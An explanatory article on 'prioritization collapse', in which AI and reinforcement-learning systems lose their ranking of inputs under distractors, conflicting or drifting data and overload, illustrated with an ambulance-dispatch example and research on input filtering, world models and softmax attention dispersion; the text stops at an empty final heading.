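# Prioritization collapse in AI systems with many, conflicting or fast-changing inputs

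## What it means for a system to lose its priorities

Prioritization collapse occurs when a decision system loses a large part of its ability to rank its inputs or possible actions by importance, although good performance was still possible. It can affect any system that receives more than it can act on at once, including many artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A working system deals with the most important items first. When inputs multiply, contradict one another or begin to change quickly, the ranking can stop following importance.

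"Prioritization collapse" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers study the failures it covers under other names, such as distraction, overload and drift. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) comes close to describing it in a list of cognitive errors that includes attending to irrelevant information, having too little memory for a large amount of relevant information, and putting goals in the wrong order.

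### A dispatcher and some vocabulary

In a hypothetical city, a program ranks emergency calls for ambulances. Forty calls are open, six ambulances are free, and every few seconds the program must choose which call to serve next.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the basic loop that Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent (the program) acts on an environment (the city), receives an observation back, updates its internal state and picks its next action. The observation is everything that arrives at one moment, including the callers' words, the ambulances' positions and the noise on the line. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions. If the program earns a point for every patient whom an ambulance reaches in time, its return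 is the total number of points from one shift, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

Some of the program's inputs make no difference to the right decision. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) defines such inputs exactly for agents that work from images. A pixel is a distraction in a given state if changing that pixel alone never changes the best policy or the value of any action. The same definition works for any input, and an input that meets it is usually called a distractor. The make of the caller's phone is a distractor. Ice on the bridge is a distractor while every patient lives on the near side of the river, but it stops being one when somebody across the river collapses. An optimal policy ignores distractors by definition, so they can harm only an imperfect policy.

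*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) instead counts an input as relevant only if the agent's own actions can influence it, and treats everything else as a distractor. This works in the paper's simulated robot tasks. It would be a poor rule for a dispatcher, who can't influence who phones next but needs to pay attention when someone does. It is safer to judge inputs by whether they affect which action is best.

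An oracle, finally, is a comparison system that receives only the relevant inputs. Its score indicates what was achievable.

### Four pressures on a ranking

Irrelevant inputs are the most studied pressure. Their effect depends less on their number, and more on their character, than one might expect. Liu and colleagues argue that distractors are especially harmful when they resemble the true state or vary with the agent's behaviour. Suppose rush hour increases both the number of ambulances the program sends and the traffic noise on the line. The noise then correlates with the program's actions, perhaps more strongly than the outcomes of those actions do. A method that selects inputs by correlation will keep the noise and may discard something useful.

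A system cannot simply filter out conflicting inputs, because both sides of the conflict are relevant. In ambulance dispatch, for example, two witnesses may describe the same crash, one reporting a scratch and the other a death. One standing order may require the nearest ambulance to go, while another requires every district to keep one in reserve. When the system fails in such cases, it either lacks a rule of precedence or applies one wrongly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that puts a user's prompt above the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

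A system can also have too many inputs even when all of them are relevant and none conflict. For example, a system facing a hundred real emergencies can't discard any of them as irrelevant.

Inputs may, lastly, change faster than the system responds. Standard RL hides this pressure, since the environment in a typical experiment waits for the agent's move. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, drop that assumption. They measure an agent's shortfall against an ideal policy that acts at every step, and they prove that it splits into three terms:

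shortfall = learning + inaction + delay

Suppose the city changes every second and the program needs five seconds to make a decision. On four of every five steps, a default then applies, such as leaving the ambulances where they are. These steps produce the inaction term, which in the worst case does not shrink however much experience the program gains. Running five copies of the program, started a second apart, would provide a decision every second and remove the inaction term, but each decision would still rest on information five seconds old. That delay does no harm if the city is fully predictable, and does more harm as the city becomes more random.

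Ranking takes time too. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and in two board games with a clock. The agents use a slow search to find a good move, and in the three arcade games a fast reflex policy supplies moves in the meantime. A small network decides how long the search may run. The agent could stall if this decision were slow, but one pass through the network takes far less time than a search. In all five games, agents with this network outperformed agents with a single fixed search time.

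The pressures can make each other worse, as they did after the London Ambulance Service went over fully to a computer-aided dispatch system on 26 October 1992. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the system needed near-perfect information about each vehicle's location and status, which it did not get. Imperfect data produced exception messages that staff had to deal with, and these messages led to more call-backs and enquiries. People whose ambulance had not come rang again, and many of their calls were not recognised as duplicates. The inquiry found that 26 and 27 October were not exceptionally busy days by the number of incidents or patients. Most of the extra calls were duplicates and call-backs, so a good part of the overload came from the dispatching itself.

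### Failure in training and failure in use

A policy may never learn a good ranking, or it may learn one and lose it later. Liu and colleagues study failure in training, where agents learn with up to 100 distractors in the observation. Grooten and colleagues study failure in use, where a trained policy meets observations that differ from its training data, for instance because a video is playing behind the robot. Both failures can show up as the same low score, but they need different remedies. An agent that never learned the ranking needs different training or cleaner inputs. If a trained system is losing its ranking, its operators need a way to notice and a safe fallback for when the system cannot decide, such as stopping or asking a person.

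Many failures in use come from non-stationarity, which is change over time in the environment, the data or the goal. Earlier lessons may then no longer hold. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, using the example of a robot that earns rewards for touching the right objects. In virtual drift, an unfamiliar object appears, but the right response to the old ones stays the same. In real drift, touching an object that used to earn a reward now brings a punishment. For the dispatcher, virtual drift occurs when callers start sending text messages. Real drift occurs when a new treatment makes the first ten minutes after a stroke decisive, so that the same call now deserves a higher priority. A policy that still ranks inputs exactly as it learned to can therefore be wrong after real drift.

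*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes two research traditions for coping with change. Researchers who study non-stationarity generally assume a particular way the environment may change and design a decision method for it, while those who study continual learning seek an algorithm that can handle entirely new tasks as they arrive. The first approach can offer firmer guarantees, provided its assumption about the change is right.

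### Telling a collapse from other failures

Overloaded systems perform badly for many reasons, and the term "prioritization collapse" is useful only if it excludes some of them. Two conditions exclude most of the other causes. The task must still be solvable, so an oracle or a better rule must succeed where the system fails. The loss in performance must also come from the system's ranking, not from missing information or a wrong goal.

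Liu and colleagues run a practical version of this test by training the same learning algorithm on the full observation, on a filtered observation and on the oracle's inputs, then comparing the returns. In one simulated reaching task with a medium load of distractors, the average return was 12 with the full observation and 925 with the oracle's inputs, so the task was solvable and the distractors caused the failure. In a walking task with the same load, the return was 902 with the full observation and 785 with the oracle's inputs, so there was no loss. If the oracle also fails, the cause is something other than the choice of inputs.

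The oracle is told which inputs matter, so a gap between it and the agent shows that the task had a solution, but not that the agent could have found it. Liu and colleagues build their filter from a short phase in which the agent acts at random and a statistical test picks out the inputs that respond to its actions. With that filter, the agent matched the oracle in 11 of 12 settings, so in this case it could have learned which inputs matter.

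Missing information is the problem most often mistaken for a loss of priorities. Murphy distinguishes problems in which the observation reveals the state of the environment from those in which part of the state stays hidden. If the ambulances' radios are silent, no rule can reliably pick the nearest one, so a wrong choice doesn't show that the ranking is at fault. Slow hardware can also be mistaken for bad judgement. A comparison with the ideal policy of Riemer and colleagues would make this mistake, because that policy acts without any delay. Muppidi and colleagues make a fairer comparison in their Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake experiments. They give every agent the same average amount of search per frame, so any difference in score comes from when the agent uses it.

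A system with the wrong goal can also be mistaken for one that has lost its priorities. *Large AI Models Have a Prioritization Problem* (Jackson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar-sounding term for the way newsfeed-ranking algorithms and language models neglect crucial information in their outputs. Models trained for coherence or engagement may put misleading information above accurate information, and models trained to favour what is prevalent will underrepresent less common voices and cultural perspectives. This is a real problem, but it differs from prioritization collapse because such a model may be ranking just as its training objective rewards, and would do so whether it had ten inputs or ten thousand.

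By these standards London in 1992 is a mixed case. The dispatch system's crash on 4 November was caused by a minor programming error and had nothing to do with ranking. On 26 and 27 October the computer did, overall, what its designers had built it to do, but ambulances still came late, partly because the system often lacked its vehicles' locations and there were too few staff to answer the phones. The system also failed to recognise repeat calls, so the queue filled with duplicates of emergencies already on it, and this failure does count as prioritization collapse.

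### Two small models

The arithmetic below uses invented numbers. It illustrates how a ranking can fail and measures no actual system.

Suppose the program gives each call a score and serves the highest. One call is a cardiac arrest and scores 3. Each of n other calls is trivial, but the scoring is noisy, so each gets a random score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single trivial call stays below 3 with probability 0.99865. If the errors are independent, the cardiac arrest comes first with probability

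P = 0.99865ⁿ

which is about 0.99 for 10 rivals, 0.87 for 100 and 0.26 for 1,000. The cardiac arrest has not become less important and the scoring has not become noisier. There are just more chances for some trivial call to score high by luck.

The model also shows what makes matters worse or better. Let the trivial calls resemble emergencies a little, so that their mean score is 1 instead of 0, and the probability with 100 rivals drops from 0.87 to 0.10. This is the danger of look-alike distractors in miniature. Halve the noise instead, with the mean back at 0, and the right call comes first all but about once in a million times, even among 1,000 rivals. So a better scorer would succeed, and if one is feasible the failure meets the test for a collapse. Capacity matters as well. Among 1,000 rivals only 1.35 on average outscore the cardiac arrest, and a city that can answer the top five calls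 at once will reach it about 99 times in 100. (Neural networks that blend items by softmax weights, instead of picking a winner, run into a related difficulty.)

The other model concerns old readings. Suppose the importance of a call wanders up and down around an average, and that it has a correlation time T, roughly the time over which it forgets its earlier value. A reading of age L then correlates with the present importance as

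correlation = exp(−L/T)

which is 0.37 when L equals T and 0.05 when L is three times T. The formula holds for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that fluctuates at random and drifts back towards its mean. Ornee and Sun (2019), in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*, work out how best to track such a quantity from readings that arrive late. The best estimate multiplies the old reading's distance from the average by exp(−L/T), so that it slides back towards the average as the reading ages. A call that stood 3 standard deviations above average three correlation times ago deserves an estimate of only 0.15 now, and a fresh reading of 0.5 should outrank it. A program that ignores the age of its readings will get this the wrong way round.

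Readings get older as the number of open calls grows. If one assessor needs 30 seconds per call and checks the calls in order, each reading is ten minutes old before it is renewed when 20 calls are open, and half an hour old when 60 are open. With a correlation time of ten minutes, the correlation just before renewal falls from 0.37 to 0.05. Checking calls in order is also not the best use of the assessor. Ornee and Sun show that a sampler that can observe the quantity itself should send a new reading when the error of the current estimate passes a threshold, not merely when the old reading reaches a certain age. A caller who rings back to report that the patient has stopped breathing provides such a reading, if the system can match the second call to the first. If it can't, the old reading stays unchanged and the second call joins the list as a separate case.

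## Reinforcement-learning agents trained among irrelevant signals

Simulation offers the cleanest test for prioritization collapse because researchers can add irrelevant inputs to a task without changing anything else. Liu and colleagues did this with six simulated robots. Adding a few signals reduced performance modestly at most, but with fifty, some agents learned almost nothing. Liu and colleagues also built a filter, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), which recovered most of the lost performance but could discard signals that a robot outside the benchmark needs.

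### Six, fifty or a hundred added signals

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies that an agent moves by driving their joints. In reacher_hard, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a small target. In cheetah_run, a flat, two-legged cheetah must run, and in walker_walk, a two-legged figure must walk upright. The agents in this experiment receive a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images, with 6 entries for the arm, 17 for the cheetah and 24 for the walker. Returns in the suite range from 0 to 1,000.

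Liu and colleagues added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the list. Some fluctuate or oscillate on their own, like the vibration of a nearby machine. Others mimic the real signals' scale, variance and persistence over time, so they can't be identified by their individual statistics. The rest depend only on elapsed time and noise, but they look like the rewards of a robot settling into a run because they rise and level off over the episode and oscillate at the pace of a stride.

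None of these signals affects how the body moves or what rewards its actions earn, so a policy that ignored them would do exactly as well as it did without them. The oracle receives only the original list. For each setting, Liu and colleagues trained five agents for 300,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common RL algorithm, and averaged their returns.

| Task | Real signals | Distractors | Distractors per real signal | Full observation | With IBD | Oracle |
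|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacher_hard | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 748 | 939 | 925 |
| reacher_hard | 6 | 50 | 8.3 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| reacher_hard | 6 | 100 | 16.7 | 8 | 907 | 925 |
| cheetah_run | 17 | 6 | 0.4 | 508 | 429 | 472 |
| cheetah_run | 17 | 50 | 2.9 | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| cheetah_run | 17 | 100 | 5.9 | 63 | 436 | 472 |
| walker_walk | 24 | 6 | 0.3 | 857 | 854 | 785 |
| walker_walk | 24 | 50 | 2.1 | 902 | 792 | 785 |
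| walker_walk | 24 | 100 | 4.2 | 414 | 842 | 785 |

The arm and the cheetah both meet the test for prioritization collapse. With 50 distractors, the arm lost almost all of its return, and the cheetah's return was about a quarter of the oracle's. Walker_walk shows no collapse with 50 distractors. Its agents outscored the oracle, though the difference may be chance, since the oracle's runs had a standard deviation of 128. The walker's return fell, to 414, only with 100 distractors.

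The six distractors in the smallest set all fluctuate by themselves, and mimics and clock-followers appear only in the larger sets. The distractors became more deceptive as well as more numerous between the 6- and 50-distractor sets, so the arm's fall from 748 to 12 can't be attributed to their number alone. The mixture hardly changes between 50 and 100 distractors (56% mimics, then 60%), so the walker's drop from 902 to 414 is better evidence that number matters.

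### A fitted law and its range

Fifty distractors ruined the arm and spared the walker, so the absolute count is a poor predictor. Liu and colleagues found the number of distractors per real signal more useful. They ran a denser sweep on the same three tasks, with 6 to 150 distractors and three agents per setting, and fitted a line on logarithmic axes:

return ÷ oracle's return ∝ (distractors ÷ real signals)^−1.71

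Each doubling of the ratio leaves 2^−1.71, or about 31%, of the return. A second doubling leaves about 9%.

The fit covers only settings with at least as many distractors as real signals, up to a ratio of 25. Below a ratio of one, the network has enough capacity to ignore the few extra inputs. The fit is based on 13 points from three tasks and accounts for 73% of the variation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 1.08 to 2.23, so doubling the ratio might leave anything from 21% to 47% of the original value. Liu and colleagues call the law descriptive and claim no universal exponent.

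Their caution is justified. The fitted law puts the halfway point near 1.7 distractors per real signal, which implies that the walker with 50 distractors should have kept about a third of the oracle's return, but it kept all of it. At roughly four distractors per real signal, the arm had collapsed in the dense sweep, while the walker in the main experiment still earned half the oracle's return. The ratio of distractors to real signals is a better guide than the number of distractors, but the task clearly matters too.

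### Why correlation picks the wrong signals

An engineer might try to repair the collapse by measuring which signals vary with the agent's actions and discarding the others. Liu and colleagues give a small construction in which this goes wrong. A hidden cause C varies at random and feeds into both the action and a distractor:

action = C + small noise

distractor = C + small noise

next state = β × action + larger noise

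The action affects the next state but not the distractor. In an invented example, C has a variance of 1, each small noise has a variance of 0.1, the larger noise has a variance of 1, and β is 1. A filter would then measure a correlation of 0.91 between the action and the distractor, but only 0.72 between the action and the state it changes. Both correlations are accurate, so more data would not correct the mistake of treating them as measures of influence.

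If the agent picks its actions at random, C no longer influences them, so their correlation with the distractor drops to zero. Their correlation with the next state stays at 0.72 if the random actions are as spread out as the old ones. In the dispatcher example, C was rush hour. Sending ambulances out at random for a while would have shown that the traffic noise was irrelevant, but no city would accept the consequences.

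Liu and colleagues tested several filters that rely on passive observation, and gave each one the number of signals to keep. One ranks signals by their mutual information with the actions, a general measure of statistical dependence. Another ranks them by variance, and a third by how much the action improves a prediction of the signal's next value. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, agents with these filters earned 12, 7 and 7, no better than agents with no filter. On walker_walk with 50 distractors, agents with no filter earned 902 and agents with the three filters earned only 129, 84 and 220, so a bad filter can cause a collapse where the distractors alone did not.

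A stronger passive method trains a network to infer the action from the observations before and after it, then ranks signals by how much the network's inferences depend on them. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, it picked four real signals and two distractors, and the return was 28. The method could keep only six signals, so each distractor displaced a real one, which probably explains why such a small error reduced the return so much.

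In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a hidden, slowly varying process to the simulations that influenced both the actions and 12 extra distractors. The mutual-information filter's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.40 (1 is perfect), and the filter admitted an average of 8.5 of the 12 distractors. IBD's accuracy stayed at about 0.95. The researchers scored only the choice of signals and did not train agents on the results. Related failures occur in agents that follow the wrong one of two cues and in language models distracted by irrelevant text.

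### Randomize, test, mask

IBD applies the random draw from the construction above to a real agent. It works as follows.

1. The agent runs 80 episodes of 200 steps under a simple probing policy that moves the joints in waves and reacts weakly to the robot's state.
2. The agent runs 80 more episodes in which a random draw replaces every action.
3. For each signal and each episode, IBD computes the average size of the signal's change over 1 step, over 5 and over 10. The longer intervals are there because an action may take several steps to reach a signal.
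4. A standard statistical test compares the two sets of episodes. If a signal moves differently when the actions are random, actions must influence it. A correction for running many tests at once aims to keep false finds to 5% of the accepted signals.
5. IBD sets every other signal to zero, and ordinary training begins.

A mimic fails the test even if it closely resembles a joint angle, because it behaves the same way in both sets of episodes. The agent needs the probing only once. It runs for 32,000 steps, which take two or three minutes on one processor core, compared with about 27 minutes for a training run.

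The filter raised the arm's return with 50 distractors from 12 to 929. Across all 12 settings, including three other tasks with 50 distractors each, about 95% of the signals IBD kept were real, and it kept about 95% of the real signals. The same selection worked with TD3, a different RL algorithm. On walker_walk with 100 distractors, TD3's return was 142 with the full observation, 734 with IBD and 781 with the oracle's inputs.

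IBD reportedly matched the oracle in 11 of 12 settings. The exception appears to be finger_spin, where an agent flicks a hinged body to keep it spinning. Returns there were 365 on the full observation, 587 with IBD and 775 for the oracle. IBD kept every real signal and almost no distractors in this task, so something else caused the shortfall, possibly the wide spread between runs. In hopper_hop, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, IBD matched the oracle only because all three agents failed, with returns of 0, 6 and 6. Liu and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since the agent rarely happens to find behaviour that earns a reward. This failure is not a case of prioritization collapse, and filtering the inputs could not fix it.

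IBD also relies on assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a benchmark than in the real world. It requires randomizing the robot's actions, which is harmless in simulation but may be dangerous on a road. The causal structure must not change during the probing. Each signal should respond to actions either fully or not at all, although IBD found signals in which only about 5% of the variation came from actions. Actions must also affect the statistic IBD measures, which is a signal's change from step to step. IBD therefore misses an action that shifts a signal's average level without altering these changes. On reacher_hard, it missed all six signals that Liu and colleagues had built this way, while a second test on the average level found all six. False detections came to 8.7% in their check, above the 5% target. A stricter correction eliminated them but reduced the share of real signals found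 by about two percentage points.

### A threat the agent cannot influence

Suppose a delivery robot waits to cross a road and one of its signals gives the position of an approaching lorry. The lorry's position follows the same distribution whatever the robot does, so IBD would mask the signal and the trained policy would never receive it. Yet the lorry's position affects which action is best, so the signal is not a distractor. Liu and colleagues' benchmark could not have exposed this error, because every real signal in it responds to its robot and every added signal is irrelevant.

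Whether IBD keeps the lorry signal depends largely on how the sensor reports it. If the signal gives the distance between lorry and robot, the robot's own steps change it and IBD will keep it. IBD kept the arm's target in the Control Suite's reaching task for this reason, since the observation gives the offset between the arm's tip and the target, which changes with every movement. Had it given the target's own coordinates, IBD would presumably have discarded them, leaving the arm with no information about where to reach. IBD could be changed to also keep every signal that predicts reward, but this could readmit distractors that track elapsed time, since they rise over the episode much as rewards do.

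Some evidence for this worry comes from agents that learn from camera images. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen methods on an easier version of the reaching task with distracting video. Their own method, VIBES, scored 930, and a simplified variant scored 925. The next best scored 598. They suspect that many methods favour the parts of a scene that the agent's actions move, and so lose track of the target, which appears at a random spot and does not move, but they did not test this directly.

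Their criterion for relevance would keep the lorry. It treats two histories as equivalent only if every action brings the same rewards and prospects in both, and a robot that steps out has worse prospects if there is a lorry. *CF-JEPA* (2026), by contrast, describes a system that plans with only the controllable part of its internal state, on the assumption that distractors lie in the uncontrollable part. The system receives its goal separately, as an image, so it cannot lose the target as the other methods may have done, but it could still ignore the lorry because the robot does not control it.

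### World models that learn the background

Selecting signals by whether the agent can control them can also let irrelevant ones through. A dancer's shadow, for example, responds to every movement but has no bearing on the dance. Such distractors especially harm agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. These agents can practise inside their own predictions, so they need less experience of the real environment.

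Dreamer, an influential family of reinforcement-learning agents, compresses each camera image into a compact internal state. The state must allow one part of the network to redraw the image and another to predict the reward. It must also be predictable from the previous state and action. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network is trained to redraw images because rewards alone carry too little information to teach it to see, whereas an image supplies thousands of pixels to learn from. The paper adds that redrawing helps as long as most of the image is relevant, but if a video plays behind the robot, the same training pushes the network to store the video.

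A calculation with invented numbers shows the incentive. In a 64-by-64 image, the robot might cover 300 of the 4,096 pixels. If the error starts out evenly spread across the pixels, drawing the robot perfectly removes 7% of it, while halving the background's error removes 46%. A still background does limited harm because the network can learn it once and redraw it from memory, but a moving one takes up room in the state at every step.

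Kim and colleagues remove the incentive to represent distractions by training the network to redraw only the relevant objects. A segmentation model outlines these objects after fine-tuning on as few as one to ten labelled examples. With perfect outlines, their agents performed as well among distractions as in the original environments. This works when a person can say in advance which objects matter.

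The Distracting Control Suite, published by Stone and colleagues in 2021, gave the field a common benchmark for this problem. It plays natural videos behind the Control Suite's robots, varies the robots' colours and moves the camera. In the comparison by Freed and colleagues, the best of the three methods whose scores come from Stone and colleagues' paper averages 343 over six tasks, compared with 277 for DreamerV3 and 701 for VIBES. VIBES does not redraw the image. Instead, its state must predict the reward, and must also predict the next state as well as a second network that has access to the full history. If the state lacks useful information, the second network predicts better, and training pushes the state to include what is missing. A state that stored everything would also meet these requirements, so VIBES separately limits how much the state can hold, which pushes it to discard distractors.

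*MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces Dreamer's trouble with video backgrounds to a conflict within its training objective. One term trains the model to reconstruct the image, which favors keeping as much of the image as possible in the state. Another trains the state to be predictable, which favors discarding whatever the previous state and action did not already imply. The two terms can be compatible when the background is plain, because nearly every change in the image then comes from the robot's own movement. But every frame of a video background contains something unpredictable. The first term favors keeping it while the second favors discarding it, and this conflict also degrades the state's information about the robot.

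MInCo trains the network to describe two randomly shifted copies of each image in the same way, instead of redrawing the image. The weight on predictability starts near zero and grows exponentially up to a cap, so the network learns to describe images before it learns to predict. A smaller term trains the network to recover the action from successive images. On six tasks, Dreamer's average return fell from 809 with plain backgrounds to 255 with video backgrounds, while MInCo's fell from 850 to 819. Dreamer's return dropped from 902 to 588 on a walking task, but from 811 to 156 on one where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The cart is small in the image, which fits the pixel arithmetic above. MInCo did much worse when the weight on predictability was constant, and Dreamer improved when Sun and colleagues added a growing weight and changed nothing else.

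Even a perfectly predictable background can distract an agent. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) tested agents with one of 2,500 patterns of coloured squares behind the robot, chosen by the elapsed time and the agent's last action. A world model can learn the patterns completely, but they are useless for choosing actions. On the cheetah task, DreamerV3's return fell from 521 with the normal background to 158. DreamerPro, a variant designed to resist distraction, fell from 908 to 40, and Denoised MDP, which separates controllable from uncontrollable features, fell from 763 to 7. The world models reproduced the patterns very well, but in some of DreamerV3's reconstructed images the cheetah had blurred or vanished into them. Unpredictability therefore cannot be the full explanation, and limited capacity must be part of it.

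Policy-shaped prediction trains the world model to reconstruct most accurately the parts of an image that most affect the policy's actions. The method calculates how much the chosen action would change if each pixel changed slightly, then averages these sensitivities within each object outlined by a segmentation model. It weights reconstruction errors on each object in proportion to that average. It spreads a tenth of the weight evenly over the image, because an untrained policy is sensitive to irrelevant details and the world model would otherwise learn to neglect the relevant ones. It also removes from the image encoding information about the agent's last action, which the world model already receives directly.

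With policy-shaped prediction, the cheetah scored 383 against a background of predictable patterns, compared with 200 for the best rival world model, and 712 against the normal background. Without averaging over objects, its score with the patterns fell to 188. On a harder task, in which a one-legged robot must stand up, one run in three succeeded, compared with none of the twelve runs using other world models. But DrQ-v2, an agent with no world model, beat policy-shaped prediction on both tasks, scoring 565 on the cheetah. Its image network learns as part of the policy and gains nothing from reproducing the background. For these patterns at least, most of the damage seems to come from training the agent to predict images.

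### Larger networks and longer training

Scale might make such remedies unnecessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently large policy could learn to ignore distractors, but they trained all their agents with one small network and one budget of steps. The exponent of 1.71 applies to that setup, and a larger network might lose less. The hidden-cause construction does not rule this out, because an agent in training varies its own actions at random to some degree, so its experience contains evidence that passive observation lacks. The main question is how much extra size and training it would take.

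In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer networks of half, normal and double size on the cheetah task. Against a plain background, returns barely changed with size, so even the smallest network had enough capacity for the task. Against a complex background, returns rose with size but stayed far lower. The task needed no more information than before, and the additional capacity went largely to the background.

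Increasing a network's size helps more when the background is static. Freed and colleagues placed a robot arm in front of photographs of real rooms, each of which stayed fixed for a whole episode. DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored 434 on lifting a cube and 105 on turning a tap. With 10.5 million, it scored 607 and 851. The larger network had not learned to ignore the rooms, however. Of the internal states most similar to a given one, 41% came from the same room, compared with about 1% by chance. For VIBES, which performed about as well with a third of the parameters, the figure was 8% on the cube task and 6% on the tap task. A large network can evidently store information about the room and still do the task. On the moving videos of the Distracting Control Suite, the same large DreamerV3 averaged only 277.

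*StarWM* (2026) trained agents for one million steps with plain backgrounds, but for three million with videos that changed smoothly from frame to frame, to give the agents time to converge. Smooth video is especially hard for methods that look for whatever stays consistent over time, because both the robot and the background then do.

Training among distractors does not reliably solve the problem either. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to eight moving look-alikes of the target object to three planning tasks, leaving the actions, goal and target's path unchanged. They trained and tested each system at the same level of distraction. With eight look-alikes, existing world models kept an average of 42.0% of the success rate they had with none, while the new system, ConfigWM, kept 83.8%. ConfigWM uses a text description of the task to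 select what enters the state, so an object can be the target under one instruction and a distractor under another. The other systems did not have this help, and ConfigWM also trained on matched pairs of images with and without the look-alikes.

These comparisons leave out the largest world models. Freed and colleagues excluded DreamerV4 because it learns many tasks at once from recordings of people, which makes a like-for-like test difficult. They describe it as making the opposite trade-off to VIBES. VIBES discards whatever the current reward does not depend on, so it stays small but must relearn its state when the reward changes. DreamerV4 learns from unlabelled video without reference to any one task, so it can still use what it has learned when the goal changes, but it needs a much larger model and far more data.

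## Picking the most important item from a growing set

A network can fail to prioritize correctly even when every input is relevant and the ranking rule is trivial. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, trained a small network to find the highest-priority item in a set. It succeeded on 98.6% of sets with 16 items, the largest size it was trained on, but on only 22.6% of sets with 4,096. Part of the cause is softmax, the function that most language models use to decide how much each input counts. Sharper versions of softmax, which concentrate weight on fewer items, recover some of the accuracy, and a network that compares the items with one another recovers almost all of it. But a sharp network can also put too much weight on a single item that doesn't matter.

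### How attention weighs items

Attention lets a network combine any number of items, such as the words of a prompt or the open calls on the dispatcher's list. For each item, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key used for matching and a value that holds what the item contributes to the result. It also computes a query, which represents the kind of item to look for. It scores each item by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the products, so an item scores high when its key resembles the query.

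Softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of an item = exp(its score ÷ t) ÷ (sum of exp(score ÷ t) over all items)

The weights are positive and sum to one. The network multiplies each item's value by its weight and adds up the results. The temperature t controls how strongly the top scores dominate. If three calls score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top call's weight approaches one.

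A unit that performs this operation is called an attention head. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, stacks many layers, each with several heads and a feedforward network that processes every item separately. The heads blend items instead of picking one because blending makes them easier to train. A small change in a score slightly changes the blend, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust the score. If the heads picked a single item, most small changes would have no effect, and Veličković and colleagues note that large Transformers tend to train poorly with this kind of selection.

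In a blend, a thousand trivial calls can outweigh the cardiac arrest even if each one scores lower, because their small weights add up. The noisy-ranking model of the ambulance dispatcher did not have this risk, because a trivial call had to outscore the cardiac arrest to displace it.

### Sixteen items in training, thousands in the test

In the maximum-retrieval task, each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. Veličković and colleagues gave the network a single attention head, so its attention weights show directly which items the answer depends on. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on sets of up to 16,384 without changing how they drew the priorities.

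Accuracy fell to 81.3% with 256 items and to 12.4% with 16,384, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. At the set sizes used in training, nearly all the weight went to the right item. As the sets grew, the weight spread over more items until it was close to uniform.

A short program that reads through the list and stores the highest priority found so far would solve the task at any size. The network receives all the information it needs and its goal never changes, so this is an unusually pure case of prioritization collapse, in which only the number of items grows.

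Veličković and colleagues saw the same tendency in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for the maximum of a list and measured the entropy of the attention weights in its first layer. Entropy is higher when the weights are spread more widely, and it rose as the list grew.

### Why the weights must spread

A short proof explains the pattern. Suppose all scores lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and let d be the difference. The top of the fraction that defines an item's weight is at most exp(M/t). The bottom is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m/t). So for every item,

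weight ≤ exp(M/t) ÷ (n × exp(m/t)) = exp(d/t) ÷ n

If d and t stay fixed while n grows, every weight shrinks towards zero, including the most important item's. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

The lemma needs a fixed d, and the paper's main theorem shows that a Transformer has one. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary, so its inputs lie in a bounded region. A feedforward network is continuous, so it maps this region to another bounded one. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which stays within the region they span. The queries, keys and scores therefore stay bounded in every layer, however long the input is, so every head that attends to the whole input must eventually disperse as the input grows.

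How soon this happens depends on d. Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured an average spread of 5.69 across its heads. The table uses this figure with a temperature of 1.

| Items | Upper limit on any weight | Top item's weight, rivals all at the bottom of the range | Top item's weight, rivals spread evenly over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no limit below 1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
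| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |

The top item gets the most weight when its rivals are all at the bottom of the range. Rivals in the middle take much more of the weight. If the rivals are spread evenly across the range, the top item gets little more than a quarter of the weight, even in a set of 16.

Heads also differ widely from the average. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which could let a head keep half its weight on one item against 2.6 million others at the bottom of the range. In the larger Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.74, enough for more than 100 trillion. Dispersion in such a head is certain in theory, but it won't matter for any input the model will receive, provided the head gives the right item the top score.

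### How much a small weight matters

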